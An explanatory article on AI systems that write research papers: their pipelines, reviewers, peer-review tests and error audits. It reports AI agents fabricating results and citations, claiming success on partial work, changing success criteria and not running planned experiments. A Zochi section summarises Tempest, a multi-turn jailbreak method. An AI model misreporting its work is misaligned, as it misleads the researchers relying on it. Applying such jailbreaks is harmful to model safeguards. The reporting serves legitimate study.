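# AI Systems That Write Research Papers: Quality, Compute Costs and Effects on AI Development

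## How an AI system produces a research paper

Since 2024 several groups have built AI systems that produce whole research papers. Such a system takes a topic, forms a question, searches the literature, writes and runs the experiments, and typesets the result with figures and references, all within hours or days. Most of these systems work on machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI, because experiments in that field are computer programs and need no laboratory. A machine-written paper is one whose text, and usually its idea and experiments too, came from such a system. The term excludes papers whose human authors used a chatbot to polish the English, although the two kinds can look alike in print.

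The first system to cover the whole process was The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes the enlarged system. A longer version of that article (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) has the same title but lists the authors in a different order and includes the prompts in an appendix. A second company, Analemma, ran its Fully Automated Research System (FARS) in public in 2026, and *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes its design.

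### What a paper contains, and what it takes to make one

A typical machine-learning paper proposes a method or tests a claim about existing methods. It contains, in order, an abstract, an introduction, related work, the method, the experimental setup, the results, a conclusion and the references. The paper's claims depend mostly on the results. Authors usually run their method on a benchmark (a shared dataset with an agreed measure of success) and compare it with baselines, which are existing methods tested under the same conditions. In an ablation, they remove one component of the method at a time to see which ones affect the results. Training starts from random numbers, so careful authors repeat each run with several random seeds and report how much the results vary.

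The system that does all this is built around a language model, which reads and produces text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Companies measure and price the model's use by the token. On its own, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs the commands in that text, returns the output, and prompts the model for the next step. This program and its standing instructions are called the scaffold.

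The experiments also use graphics processors (GPUs), and this use is measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one hour's use of one chip. Tokens and GPU-hours are counted separately. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) shows a screen from a session more than eight hours old in which six training runs occupy the GPUs while the agent waits for its next scheduled check and uses no tokens. The code, logs, data and raw results that accumulate during the work are the paper's artifacts.

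### How referees score papers

Machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences, including ICLR and NeurIPS, two of the largest. Under ICLR's 2026 guide, each referee considers what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and properly placed in the literature, whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the result matters. The referee writes a review with a recommendation, the authors reply and may revise, and the referee then sends a final recommendation to an area chair, the senior person in charge of the paper. NeurIPS opened its 2026 reviewing period on May 29 and scheduled decisions for September 24, almost four months later.

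The ICLR guide makes supplementary material, including code, optional reading for reviewers. They therefore ordinarily judge the manuscript and assume that the authors ran the experiments they describe.

Review scores are hard to compare because conferences and studies use different scales. ICLR's 2026 form offered 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with 6 as the acceptance threshold, plus sub-scores from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution. In 2025, NeurIPS replaced its ten-point scale with one from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), so its top score is the same number as ICLR's acceptance threshold. In studies of machine-written papers, the AI Scientist's built-in reviewer uses the older ten-point NeurIPS form, while the volunteers who graded FARS papers used ICLR's numbers with a rubric that did not penalise short papers.

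### Ideas and the literature search

These systems need very little input to start. The later version of The AI Scientist needs one broad theme. FARS started with nine topics, including continual learning (models that take in new data without losing old skills) and memory in AI agents. Its instructions let it go beyond those topics, and 94 of its 166 papers did.

The original AI Scientist keeps an archive of ideas and shows it to the model each time it asks for another, so that new ideas vary and extend old ones. The prompt describes the model as an "ambitious AI PhD student". The model writes each idea as a structured record with a title, an outline of the experiments, and its own scores out of ten for interest, novelty and feasibility. To check novelty, the model then sends up to ten queries to Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and reads the abstracts of the top ten matches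 for each. It drops the idea if it finds a paper that overlaps heavily, and otherwise counts the idea as new. This test is fairly weak because a search with the wrong words can miss an overlapping paper, and neighbouring fields often have different names for the same technique.

FARS splits the work of developing a research proposal among four agents. A lead agent searches papers and public code and writes the proposals. A second summarizes the papers, a third criticizes candidate directions early to eliminate poor ones, and a fourth accepts each draft, rejects it or returns it for revision. Each finished proposal is built around a single hypothesis and includes an experimental design and criteria for success. It must fit a fixed computing budget and require no human labelling of data. After repeated failures, the system sends on the best draft available, so a weak proposal can still go forward.

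*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, reports that the usual problem at this stage is that ideas that look new on paper weaken once somebody implements them. It also cites benchmark results in which language models rate research proposals too favourably. This matters for both systems because each uses a language model to decide which ideas go forward.

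### The experiment plan

In the original AI Scientist, the plan is a list of up to five experiments. The system runs them in order and revises the plan after each result. This is enough for runs of a few minutes. Tang and colleagues describe two tendencies of current models that ruin studies lasting hours or days: the models try to do everything in a single pass, and they mark a task complete after a shallow attempt.

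Their remedy is a machine-readable plan, which they call an experiment contract. A planning agent reads the proposal, looks at how related studies set up their experiments, and writes the plan in JSON, a text format that programs can parse. The plan consists of separate items, each with ordered and concrete steps, and each item belongs to one of five categories:

- preparing the software environment
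- running the baselines
- running the main experiments
- evaluating whether the method had the expected effect
- further analysis

A program checks the format, required fields, category names and order, and returns a faulty plan with a description of the specific errors. The fourth category acts as a gate. If the main experiments do not support the hypothesis, FARS uses no compute for further analysis and can write the project up as a negative result. Conferences are somewhat open to such papers. NeurIPS, for example, lists negative results among its contribution types for 2026.

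A format check does not measure the quality of an experiment, so a plan will still pass if it uses one small dataset where the claim needs five, or if its baselines are outdated. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 papers. They noticed that all three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when the papers' own related-work sections mentioned newer ones.

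### Code and runs

The two versions of The AI Scientist differ most at the experiment stage. In the template-based version, a human supplies a small working program that reproduces a standard experiment, such as training a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, edits the program to carry out the idea. The system then runs the edited code, with a limit of two hours per experiment. If the code crashes or exceeds the limit, the system sends the error message back to Aider, which can try up to four more times. After each experiment, Aider writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal. Starting from working code avoids many problems, but it limits every paper to what the template can do.

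The template-free version writes its own code from scratch and searches through many attempts, arranged as a tree. Each node of the tree holds one attempt: a plan, a script, the results, the plots and any error messages. The search repeats a short cycle:

1. A model (Claude Sonnet 4 in the published set-up) writes a plan and a script, and the system runs the script.
2. If the script crashes, the system labels the node buggy. If it runs, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and a misleading or unlabelled chart also makes the node buggy.
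3. The system picks several existing nodes to build on. With a preset probability it takes a buggy one. Otherwise it takes the working node that another model ranks highest on its results, its training behaviour and its plots.
4. From each chosen node it grows a new attempt, a repair if the parent was buggy and a refinement if the parent worked. The new attempts run in parallel, each for an hour at most.

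This search has four stages. The first ends when a basic prototype runs. The second tunes the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) until training is stable on at least two datasets. The third carries out the research agenda and the fourth runs ablations, and both end when their computing budget runs out. After each stage, a model selects the most promising attempt, and the next stage builds only on that attempt. The whole process, from idea to manuscript, takes from several hours to more than fifteen.

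A system that picks the best of many noisy attempts may pick one that scored well by luck. Yamada and colleagues partly counter this with special nodes that rerun an experiment under different random seeds and others that compute the mean and spread of the results.

The harness in FARS, its controlling program, hands the items of the plan to an experiment agent one at a time rather than arranging them in a tree. For each item, the agent first writes an execution plan, and a separate review agent compares it with the proposal and sends it back until it fits. The experiment agent runs the item only after the execution plan passes this review. It then assesses its own work, and the harness independently checks that the required output files are complete. Tang and colleagues justify the double check by saying that an agent that controls both the work and the report on it drifts by adding experiments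 nobody asked for, changing the criteria for success, or claiming success on partial results.

Much of the rest of the system deals with technical failures. The agent works on top of a fixed base of pre-installed software that it cannot break, and it can consult a library of verified code examples. The system saves each finished item immediately, so a crash on the second day does not destroy the first day's results. All projects share a cluster of 160 graphics processors.

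The agents save everything they produce at each stage, including proposals, plans, code, logs, results and drafts, in a shared workspace. They use it as common memory, and outsiders can inspect it later. The agents pass work from one stage to the next as files in this workspace, so even failed projects leave a record.

The most damaging errors here are silent ones, where the code runs but implements the wrong method. Kong and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of 212 tasks, in each of which a model had to write code for a new machine-learning method. The best model at the time solved 37.3% of them, and 58.6% of the errors were silent. More retries would not have caught the silent errors, because a retry starts from an error message and these errors don't produce one. Models have since become much better at coding.

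### Analysis and writing

After the experiments, the system writes up its results. The template-based AI Scientist uses Aider to plot the results and describe each plot in a notes file. It then fills in a blank conference template section by section, from introduction to conclusion, leaving related work for last. To find references, it searches Semantic Scholar for up to twenty rounds, notes where and why to cite each paper, and copies the bibliographic entry from the database. It makes a final pass to remove repetition, and a program sends typesetting errors back to it for correction. The template-free version has a reasoning model write the manuscript directly and uses the image-reading model again to check that captions match their figures.

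The prompts tell the model to use only real results and real citations, but the original design has no step that compares the finished text with the data line by line.

FARS includes such a comparison. Before the system drafts any text, an analysis agent goes through the workspace and draws up what Tang and colleagues call a blueprint, which links each central claim to the experiments that support it, the files that hold the numbers, the planned figures and tables, and the relevant literature. A writing agent then drafts each section from its part of the blueprint. During revision, the system checks citations, traces the numbers in the text and tables back to the source files, and looks for claims that go beyond the evidence. Settling the claims first is meant to keep the writing agent from adding new ones as it drafts.

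These links help only if the underlying experiment was sound and the check works. Graders of FARS papers had access to the artifacts and still found some invented results and citations.

### Self-review

In its last step, The AI Scientist uses an AI reviewer to score the paper as a conference referee would. The reviewer reads the PDF and produces five separate reviews under NeurIPS guidelines, and a model acting as area chair then merges them into one verdict. In the 2024 design, the scores can also be added to the archive and influence the next round of ideas.

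This reviewer is given only the manuscript, without the code or other artifacts. Like a human referee who skips the code, it can therefore miss a plausible number that no run produced. Yamada and colleagues list the faults that remain in finished papers: naive or underdeveloped ideas, wrong implementations of the main idea, thin methodology, inaccurate citations, and the same figure printed in both the main text and the appendix.

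### The same job with a general coding agent

By 2026, researchers could attempt this with commercial general-purpose coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, instead of a purpose-built system. These agents work from a command line, where they read and edit files, run programs, look at the output and try again. In a setup called ResearchArena, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code (from the Chinese company Moonshot) a topic, a computer with one graphics processor, and a short set of guidelines for each stage. One agent does everything from idea to manuscript, with a round of self-correction at each stage, and the setup uses no tree search or team of specialised agents.

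ResearchArena's guidelines specify what the agent must deliver but leave the research itself up to the agent. For the idea stage, they recommend reading the newest papers first, searching for the problem as well as the proposed method, and checking whether the same idea exists under another name. The agent must submit a proposal, a structured summary, and a folder with the text of key references. The plan is a JSON file, as in FARS, with similar categories. The two systems have much the same requirements, but FARS uses separate programs and agents to enforce them between steps, while ResearchArena mostly relies on the agent to comply.

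The three agents varied a great deal in how well they followed the guidelines. A run took about 13 hours with Claude Code, 7 with Codex and 4 with Kimi Code. Most of that time went to experiments and almost none to self-correction. Zhang and colleagues sort the failures into three kinds: results that do not match the files, experiments too small to support the claim, and plans the agent did not carry out. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, and most often failed to carry them out. Codex planned fewer than six, fabricated little, and often labelled its papers as pilot studies. Because all three agents worked from the same guidelines, the differences must come from the agents and their underlying models.

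There is some further evidence that the choice of scaffold has a limited effect. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of real AI research tasks, overall performance and the main bottlenecks stayed similar when Claude Code or Codex replaced the benchmark's own scaffold, though this comparison covered only two tasks. Yamada and colleagues instead changed the model inside The AI Scientist, and their automated reviewer rated the papers from newer models higher.

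### Automated papers and assisted papers

"AI-written" covers a wide range of practices. Zimmer and colleagues, who work in mathematics and machine learning in Berlin, sort them into five levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, classical | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, consultant | Answers questions, suggests literature | Asks and evaluates |
| 2, typist | Drafts text or code but runs nothing | Accepts, edits or rejects each piece |
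| 3, collaborator | Carries out one assigned task, including running the code | Reviews the output and sets the next task |
| 4, research associate | Runs experiments for hours or days under a research plan | Writes the outline, steers, audits |

Drafting help belongs to levels 1 and 2 because the experiments and claims are the author's own. At level 4, the agent may do most of the work, but a person supplies the question and prior knowledge, reads the reports as they come in, and is responsible for correctness and originality. The AI Scientist and FARS go a step beyond the table because nobody steers the work between the topic and the finished PDF. For 2026, ICLR asks authors to disclose any significant use of language models in ideation or writing, which covers both an introduction drafted largely by a model and a fully automated paper.

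People remain involved even in automated systems, mostly at the start and end. They write the code templates or install the software, choose the starting topics and set the computing budget. They may also choose which papers to release. The AI Scientist team submitted three papers to an ICLR workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Nobody edited the text, but the team picked the most promising outputs at every stage. It selected for fit with the workshop's theme, code that ran and correctly implemented the idea, and correct formatting. The system would have produced the same three papers without this selection, along with many others. Analemma published every paper its public run completed, but sent only a small subset to a preprint server, after people checked that subset for accuracy and valid citations. Sakana AI watermarks the papers its system produces and recommends that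 others do the same.

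## Researchers' own accounts of having AI write papers

Some researchers outside machine learning have also published accounts of having AI write papers. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, built a system called Paperwright around Anthropic's model Claude in August 2026. In *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman*, Furman (2026) describes a run from the morning of November 18. He typed one sentence asking how the UK's minimum wage increase had affected jobs, incomes and poverty, then taught a class and had lunch. Three hours after the request, he had a 90-page paper.

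Paperwright follows much the same stages as the machine-learning systems but uses existing data instead of running new experiments. It picks a question, reads the literature, gathers data, and writes and time-stamps an analysis plan before it computes any results. The time stamp matters because a researcher who sees the results first can choose whichever analysis looks best. Paperwright then drafts the paper, sends it to simulated referees, and checks every number, quotation and citation against its source. In one of the five papers on Furman's site, the planned test failed because it required the US Treasury's auction announcements to surprise investors, and the Treasury signals its plans in advance. The paper reports the failed test in full.

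The amount of human input varies. Furman (2026), in *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, says that a request is often a single line, but the site publishes the prompts, and some are far longer. The prompt for a 65-page paper on data centres and electricity prices is about 200 words long. It includes the research question, the price data and statistical estimators to use, and a suggestion to date each data centre's opening from the air permits for its backup generators. The prompt for the Treasury paper lists earlier studies and the gaps they left. These two papers are therefore better evidence that Claude can carry out a research design than that it can devise one.

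Furman gives no list of errors. Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, quotes him as saying that output from a system with fact-checking agents is "completely reliable", though less creative than the best human work. Furman is more cautious on his own site, where he says that nobody has verified or edited the papers and that they may contain mistakes. Tracing a number to its source also doesn't show that it was the right number to compute. Furman lists the papers as "By Claude", has not submitted them anywhere, and says they are not his views.

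Cunningham reports a similar time to Furman's three hours. In *Claude Code 29*, he describes having Claude Code produce a paper on marijuana legalisation and the labour market in about three and a half hours while he watched Netflix.

### Wallsten and Wheeler: more human direction

Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, kept more of the work for himself. *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI* (Wallsten, 2026) describes his report on four federal and two state programmes that subsidise broadband. The report concludes that the programmes mostly paid for service that would have come anyway. Wallsten specified the questions, designs and comparison groups, and reviewed the results at each step. Claude, running as an agent, assembled the data, wrote and ran the code, made the tables and figures, and drafted text. The project took about two weeks.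 Wallsten would once have expected it to take a year with a research assistant.

Wallsten read only some of the code. As a check, he had OpenAI's Codex write its own code and re-estimate every family of regressions in the report. Of 563 numbers in the tables, 561 matched, and the other two were rounding errors. This is a good test of the regression code, since two models from different companies are less likely to make the same mistake. It is a weaker test of the data, because Codex started from the dataset Claude had assembled and checked only parts of how Claude built it. Re-estimating the regressions also could not test whether Wallsten had picked the right comparison groups, on which the whole conclusion depends. He presents the report as his own work, and his institute has published it.

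Andrew Wheeler, a criminologist who has left academia, used spare credits on a $20 monthly subscription to produce papers he had wanted to write for years. *Adventures in using AI to write papers* (Wheeler, 2026) links to seven write-ups, on subjects such as where to place CCTV cameras fairly and how to spot near-duplicate survey responses. He spent about an hour in total on a paper about equalising false positives between groups when predicting reoffending, which involved writing a detailed prompt, reviewing Claude's output and making a few tweaks with another model, Grok. Only one paper took more than a day, mostly because its statistical models ran for over ten hours and then failed, after which he had the AI switch to a faster statistical model.

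Wheeler's main complaint is the prose, which he guesses would need another 20 hours or more of rewriting after the hour it took to get a draft. He calls the data and code mostly good as they are, but he describes no independent check of them. He doesn't claim the ideas are new, and suspects a thorough search outside criminology would turn up earlier versions. Even so, he is fairly sure he could publish all of them in mainstream or mid-tier criminology journals. He hasn't tried, so this is an informed guess.

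He has also heard from journal editors that criminology submissions roughly doubled in the past year. Furman told Irwin that anyone could now write 300 factually correct papers a year, and that he hopes economists will write better papers instead of more of them.

### Errors, and who found them

In *Claude the scientist(?)*, the neuroscientist Mike Cohen describes treating Claude Opus 4.8 as a postdoctoral researcher on a study of typing mistakes, which used a public dataset of 236 million keystrokes from 168,000 people. He worked in a browser so that he would have to run Claude's code himself and report back the results. He caught some coding errors, and a fresh instance of Claude caught others when he asked it for a review.

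The most serious problem was one of interpretation. Claude had reported that people hold a key for about 85 milliseconds less just before a mistake, but that was an average, and Cohen saw from the full distribution that the median had barely changed. A minority of odd events, an artefact of keyboard mechanics, had pulled the average down. When Cohen first raised related concerns, Claude twice gave confident but wrong explanations. These details come from a postscript that Claude generated at Cohen's invitation. In it, Claude also wrote that an unchecked version would have looked just as polished and been wrong in at least three places.

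Cohen isn't sure AI made the project any faster. Each exchange was quick, but there were many of them and he checked everything. He put the manuscript on the code-sharing site GitHub instead of the preprint server arXiv, because arXiv does not allow AI systems as co-authors and it felt wrong to list himself as the sole author.

In all these cases the person judging the paper had also commissioned it. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, also had someone else check the AI's work. In January 2026 he gave Claude Code a paper he had co-written in 2020 on universal mail voting and asked it to replicate the findings and extend them to later elections, which took it less than an hour. Graham Straus, a PhD student at UCLA, then collected the new data himself, wrote his own code without AI and went through Claude's line by line. Hall writes in Free Systems' *The 100x Research Institution*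 that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this before.

Straus and Hall (2026), in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science*, report that Claude reproduced the original estimates exactly. It also found the right date for 29 of the 30 California counties that had adopted a new voting law, and Straus at first made the same mistake on the thirtieth. Its worst omission from the data, the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington, had little effect on the result. In the main specification, Claude estimated the effect of mail voting on the Democratic vote share at 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 in Straus's version.

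Claude did much worse on analyses that went beyond the original paper. It skipped a comparison the prompt had asked for, left out the wrong election year in a robustness check, and described one analysis in the text in a way that didn't match the code. It also kept poor records of where its data came from.

Claude also made a subtler error. The 2020 paper had used the date of the California law to mark when a county switched to universal mail voting. California began mailing ballots to every voter in 2020, so the date no longer marked the switch, but Claude kept using it. When Straus counted every California county as a mail-voting county from 2020, the estimate rose to 0.9 points. A second AI re-running the regressions on Claude's dataset, as in Wallsten's check, would have confirmed Claude's estimate of 0.3, because finding the error required asking what the variable measured. Straus's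 audit is dated five days after Hall released the paper, so the checking probably took far longer than the writing.

### Earlier systems in medicine and economics

Older systems had a similar weakness on harder work. In medicine, Ifargan and colleagues built data-to-paper, a platform that takes language models from a dataset to a complete manuscript. Summarising the results in *Large language models (LLMs) demonstrated the ability to generate accurate research manuscripts*, Xi (2026) writes that the platform was reliable on simpler tasks but that human intervention remained critical as the data became more complex. Data-to-paper dates from 2024 and its models are long out of date, so these results show where the field started.

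In *Prompts-to-Paper*, Chen describes an economics paper written with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and other AI tools. Chen calls the first attempts at a mathematical model "terrible". Chen had the system write several drafts and kept the best. The finished paper cited no invented sources, but about one in every 15 to 20 citations was based on a misreading of a real source.

### Papers in bulk

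First-hand accounts are good evidence of how fast a draft can appear, what errors it contains and how many hours of human work remain, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often the method works. Everyone above had a finished paper, and people whose runs failed rarely write about them. Furman's site would show the same five papers whether he had started five runs or fifty. These researchers are also experts who could recognise a bad result in their own field, and a novice with the same subscription might miss one.

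Projects that produce papers in bulk partly solve this problem. The largest in economics is Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), which David Yanagizawa-Drott runs at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab. APE uses public data to estimate the effects of government policies and publishes its failures along with its papers. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Code runs the whole process, from idea to revised manuscript, while eleven models from seven providers rank ideas, review drafts and audit code. Finished papers then enter a tournament against published human research. A language model compares two papers at a time, in both orders, without being told which is machine-written, according to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026).

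Li (2026) reports in *The Ideation Bottleneck* that the human papers won 82.9% of their match-ups. To find out why, Li compared 912 APE papers with 41 human ones. To score the ideas alone, Li had a model briefly summarize each paper's abstract and introduction. Two models trained on past publication decisions then estimated from those summaries the chance that the idea was of top-journal quality. Another model read the full papers and scored how well each idea was carried out.

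| Measure | Human papers | APE papers | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea: average chance of top quality | 47.1% | 16.5% | 2.23 |
| Execution: average score out of 5 | 4.38 | 3.84 | 0.90 |

Only seven APE papers beat the median human paper on both measures. Within execution, the APE papers were about as good as the human papers at robustness checks and furthest behind at explaining why an effect occurs. Li attributes 71% of the overall gap to ideas, which is the idea gap's share of the sum of the two gaps in the last column. That share depends on how sharply each set of models separates good papers from bad ones, and no human referees did any of the scoring. The standard is also very high, since the human papers all come from two leading journals. Cunningham argues that it would be better to ask whether editors at the specialist journals where most economists publish would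 send such papers to referees.

If ideas are AI's main weakness, it should do better when someone else supplies the question, and there is some evidence that it does. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) presents a study by Serafin Grundl in which AI agents and human economists estimated causal effects in the same tasks. Their median estimates were similar, but the humans produced more extreme estimates. AI reviewers also ranked all three AI systems above the humans. The similarity of the median estimates is more convincing than the ranking because it doesn't depend on AI reviewers' judgment.

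APE's ideas are narrow. Li finds that 74% of its papers use difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human ones. This method compares the change over time in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. In *AI One-Shot Papers*, Goldsmith-Pinkham counts mentions of the method and gets nearly the same figure for APE, and about 35% for working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Using the method well takes judgement, because the researcher has to argue that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. But it looks mechanical, which is probably why an automated system uses it so often.

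The papers also do better on heavily studied subjects. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, measured how close each APE abstract is to its nearest neighbours among 1.7 million economics abstracts. Machine-written papers in crowded areas scored higher in the tournament, but human papers showed no such pattern. Zampa takes this as a sign that the agents rely on research they have seen before. If the AI judge simply preferred familiar topics, human papers on those topics should have scored higher too. However, there were only 41 human papers, so a real pattern among them could easily go unnoticed, and Zampa calls the interpretation suggestive.

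In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) used a language model to write finance papers in bulk. They filtered a larger pool of signals (measures that appear to predict stock returns) down to 95 and had the model write four complete papers about each. The four papers report the same result but explain it with different economic theories, one of which is that investors react slowly to news. If a model can supply a plausible theory for any finding, a theory written after the finding adds very little evidence for it.

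*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) gives the clearest count of attempts alongside results. The researchers ran an AI workflow on 4,452 replication packages, the data and code that economists publish with their articles. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. For 496, it made a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy. For 923, or about one in five, it developed a new extension consistent with the article's aims. An extension is less than a whole paper and starts from a question a human has already chosen.

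## Machine-written papers in blind peer review

In most of the projects described so far, either the person who commissioned the papers or another AI system judged them. Conference referees have no stake in the result, and if they don't know which papers a machine wrote, they can't mark those papers down for it. Yamada and colleagues tested The AI Scientist this way at an ICLR 2025 workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects studies of where deep learning falls short, including ideas that did not work.

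The team had permission from ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia. The referees knew that a few submissions came from an AI system but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing AI-written papers. The team decided in advance to withdraw its papers after review, even if they were accepted, because researchers had not yet agreed on standards for publishing such work.

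The team submitted three manuscripts, which it picked from a much larger output.

| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Attempts at the experiments | Manuscripts written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | 25 (same pool) | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

Altogether the system generated 161 ideas and wrote 37 manuscripts, and people discarded 34 of those before any referee saw them.

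The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. The paper on compositional regularisation scored 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold. Its mean of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into such a workshop. At that acceptance rate, three average submissions would yield two acceptances on average, one more than The AI Scientist got. But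 they would yield one or none about 22% of the time, so the result can't show whether the system is below average. Yamada and colleagues also reviewed the papers themselves and judged that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference.

### What the referees missed

The successful paper tested whether a neural network handles new combinations of familiar parts better when training penalizes large jumps in its internal state from one step to the next. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, and the task was to evaluate artificial arithmetic expressions. The penalty did not improve accuracy. The referees liked the clear negative result, which suited the workshop's theme, but wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should have helped. They also asked for tests on other kinds of network.

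The team then examined the code and found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. The program had drawn both sets at random from the same source without checking for duplicates. This is a serious fault in a study of unseen combinations, because a network can do well on a repeated example by remembering it. The test was therefore less likely to detect any benefit from the penalty.

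The text was also unclear about what the penalty applied to. In the code, it acted on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol before the network processes it. The referee who gave the paper a 7 described the penalty as acting on the network's hidden state, which is a different method. The paper also credited the LSTM to the wrong authors.

Referees miss such errors in human papers too, since they seldom read the code. The workshop result is therefore good evidence that The AI Scientist could write a manuscript that experts found worth discussing, but it does little to show that the experiment was sound.

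### Main-conference papers with human help

ICLR 2025 workshops accepted three of four submissions from Carl, an AI agent from the startup Autoscience, according to Buntz (2025) in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically*. Yamada and colleagues, who built a rival system, object that people wrote the related-work sections and edited several others, and that Carl's papers went to a "Tiny Papers" track with lower standards.

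The company Intology made a stronger claim for its system Zochi, which produced a paper for the main conference of ACL 2025, the leading meeting on language processing. The main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, or about one in five (ACL, 2025). Intology's *Zochi publishes a paper* reports a final meta-review score of 4, which the company says put the paper in the top 8.2% of submissions.

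The paper presents Tempest, a method for getting language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. It explores many branches of a conversation at once and builds on any partial compliance. Tempest succeeded against GPT-3.5-turbo in 100% of cases and against GPT-4 in 97%. People gave Zochi only the general field, "novel jailbreaking methods". By Intology's account, Zochi chose the direction, designed and implemented the method, ran all the experiments and wrote the text.

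People did the rest:

- They made the figures and fixed the formatting and minor writing errors.
- They checked all the results and code over several rounds of internal review.
- They wrote the replies to the referees.
- They decided that this paper was worth submitting.

The second item matters most, because the workshop paper in the ICLR test would have failed that check. An ICLR workshop had also already reviewed and accepted an earlier version of the method, called Siege. The Tempest paper shows that an AI system could supply the idea and experiments for a main-conference paper in 2025. One success doesn't show how often Zochi could do this, and Intology doesn't say how many papers Zochi wrote.

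Sakana AI has since described a similar case in more detail. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) present the successor to The AI Scientist and report that ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted a paper made with a development version of the new system. The three referees recommended strong accept, weak accept and weak reject, and the conference selected the paper for a talk. The paper extends error diffusion, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each connection should change.

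People chose that direction, the benchmarks and the rules a valid method had to follow. They also applied the best version to a new set of tasks, in which the network learns by trial and error. The system proposed variants, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text. Before submission, people added 664 words and deleted 405 in a manuscript of roughly 3,800. After acceptance, they added another 1,329 and deleted 630, mostly to answer the referees' requests for clarification.

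Some of the early edits changed the paper's claims. In a comparison of the new method with a standard one, the researchers changed "significantly exceeds" to "performs on par with". They also removed several citations that did not support the sentences they were attached to, and added a citation to the original work on error diffusion, which the system had left out. Lange and colleagues describe the paper as a human paper made with an AI tool. Its acceptance is therefore weak evidence of how the unedited draft would have done.

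### The automated reviewer

Conference experiments provide very few data points, so the AI Scientist team relies on its automated reviewer for larger comparisons. The reviewer merges five reviews into one verdict. Yamada and colleagues tested it by comparing its verdicts on past ICLR submissions with the conference's decisions. Their human benchmark was a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two separate committees judged the same papers.

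The main measure is balanced accuracy. It averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Tossing a coin would give about 50%.

| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
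| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The 2025 papers are the cleaner test because they came out after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the decisions. The automated reviewer matched the humans on balanced accuracy but made the opposite kind of error. Human committees rejected many papers that another committee accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. If a conference accepted 32 of 100 submissions, the automated reviewer would accept about 62, including 35 that the conference rejected. Its acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a paper is good.

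The balance between the two errors depends heavily on the prompt. In a smaller trial, telling the reviewer to reject when unsure cut its wrong acceptances from 45% to 18% and raised its wrong rejections from 15% to 41%, with almost no change in balanced accuracy. With the standard prompt, the reviewer rejected all three workshop submissions. After the team adjusted the prompt to workshop standards, it accepted the one that the human referees had liked.

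The comparison with humans is also inexact. The human and automated figures come from different conferences. In addition, the accepted ICLR papers in the test were revised final versions, while the rejected ones were original submissions, so some of the automated reviewer's accuracy may come from detecting more polished text.

Yamada and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that papers written by newer models scored higher with this reviewer. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in average scores (R² = 0.517), though each average covers only three or six papers. Papers by the newest models scored close to the borderline for a workshop. Scores also rose when the system could run more experiments per paper.

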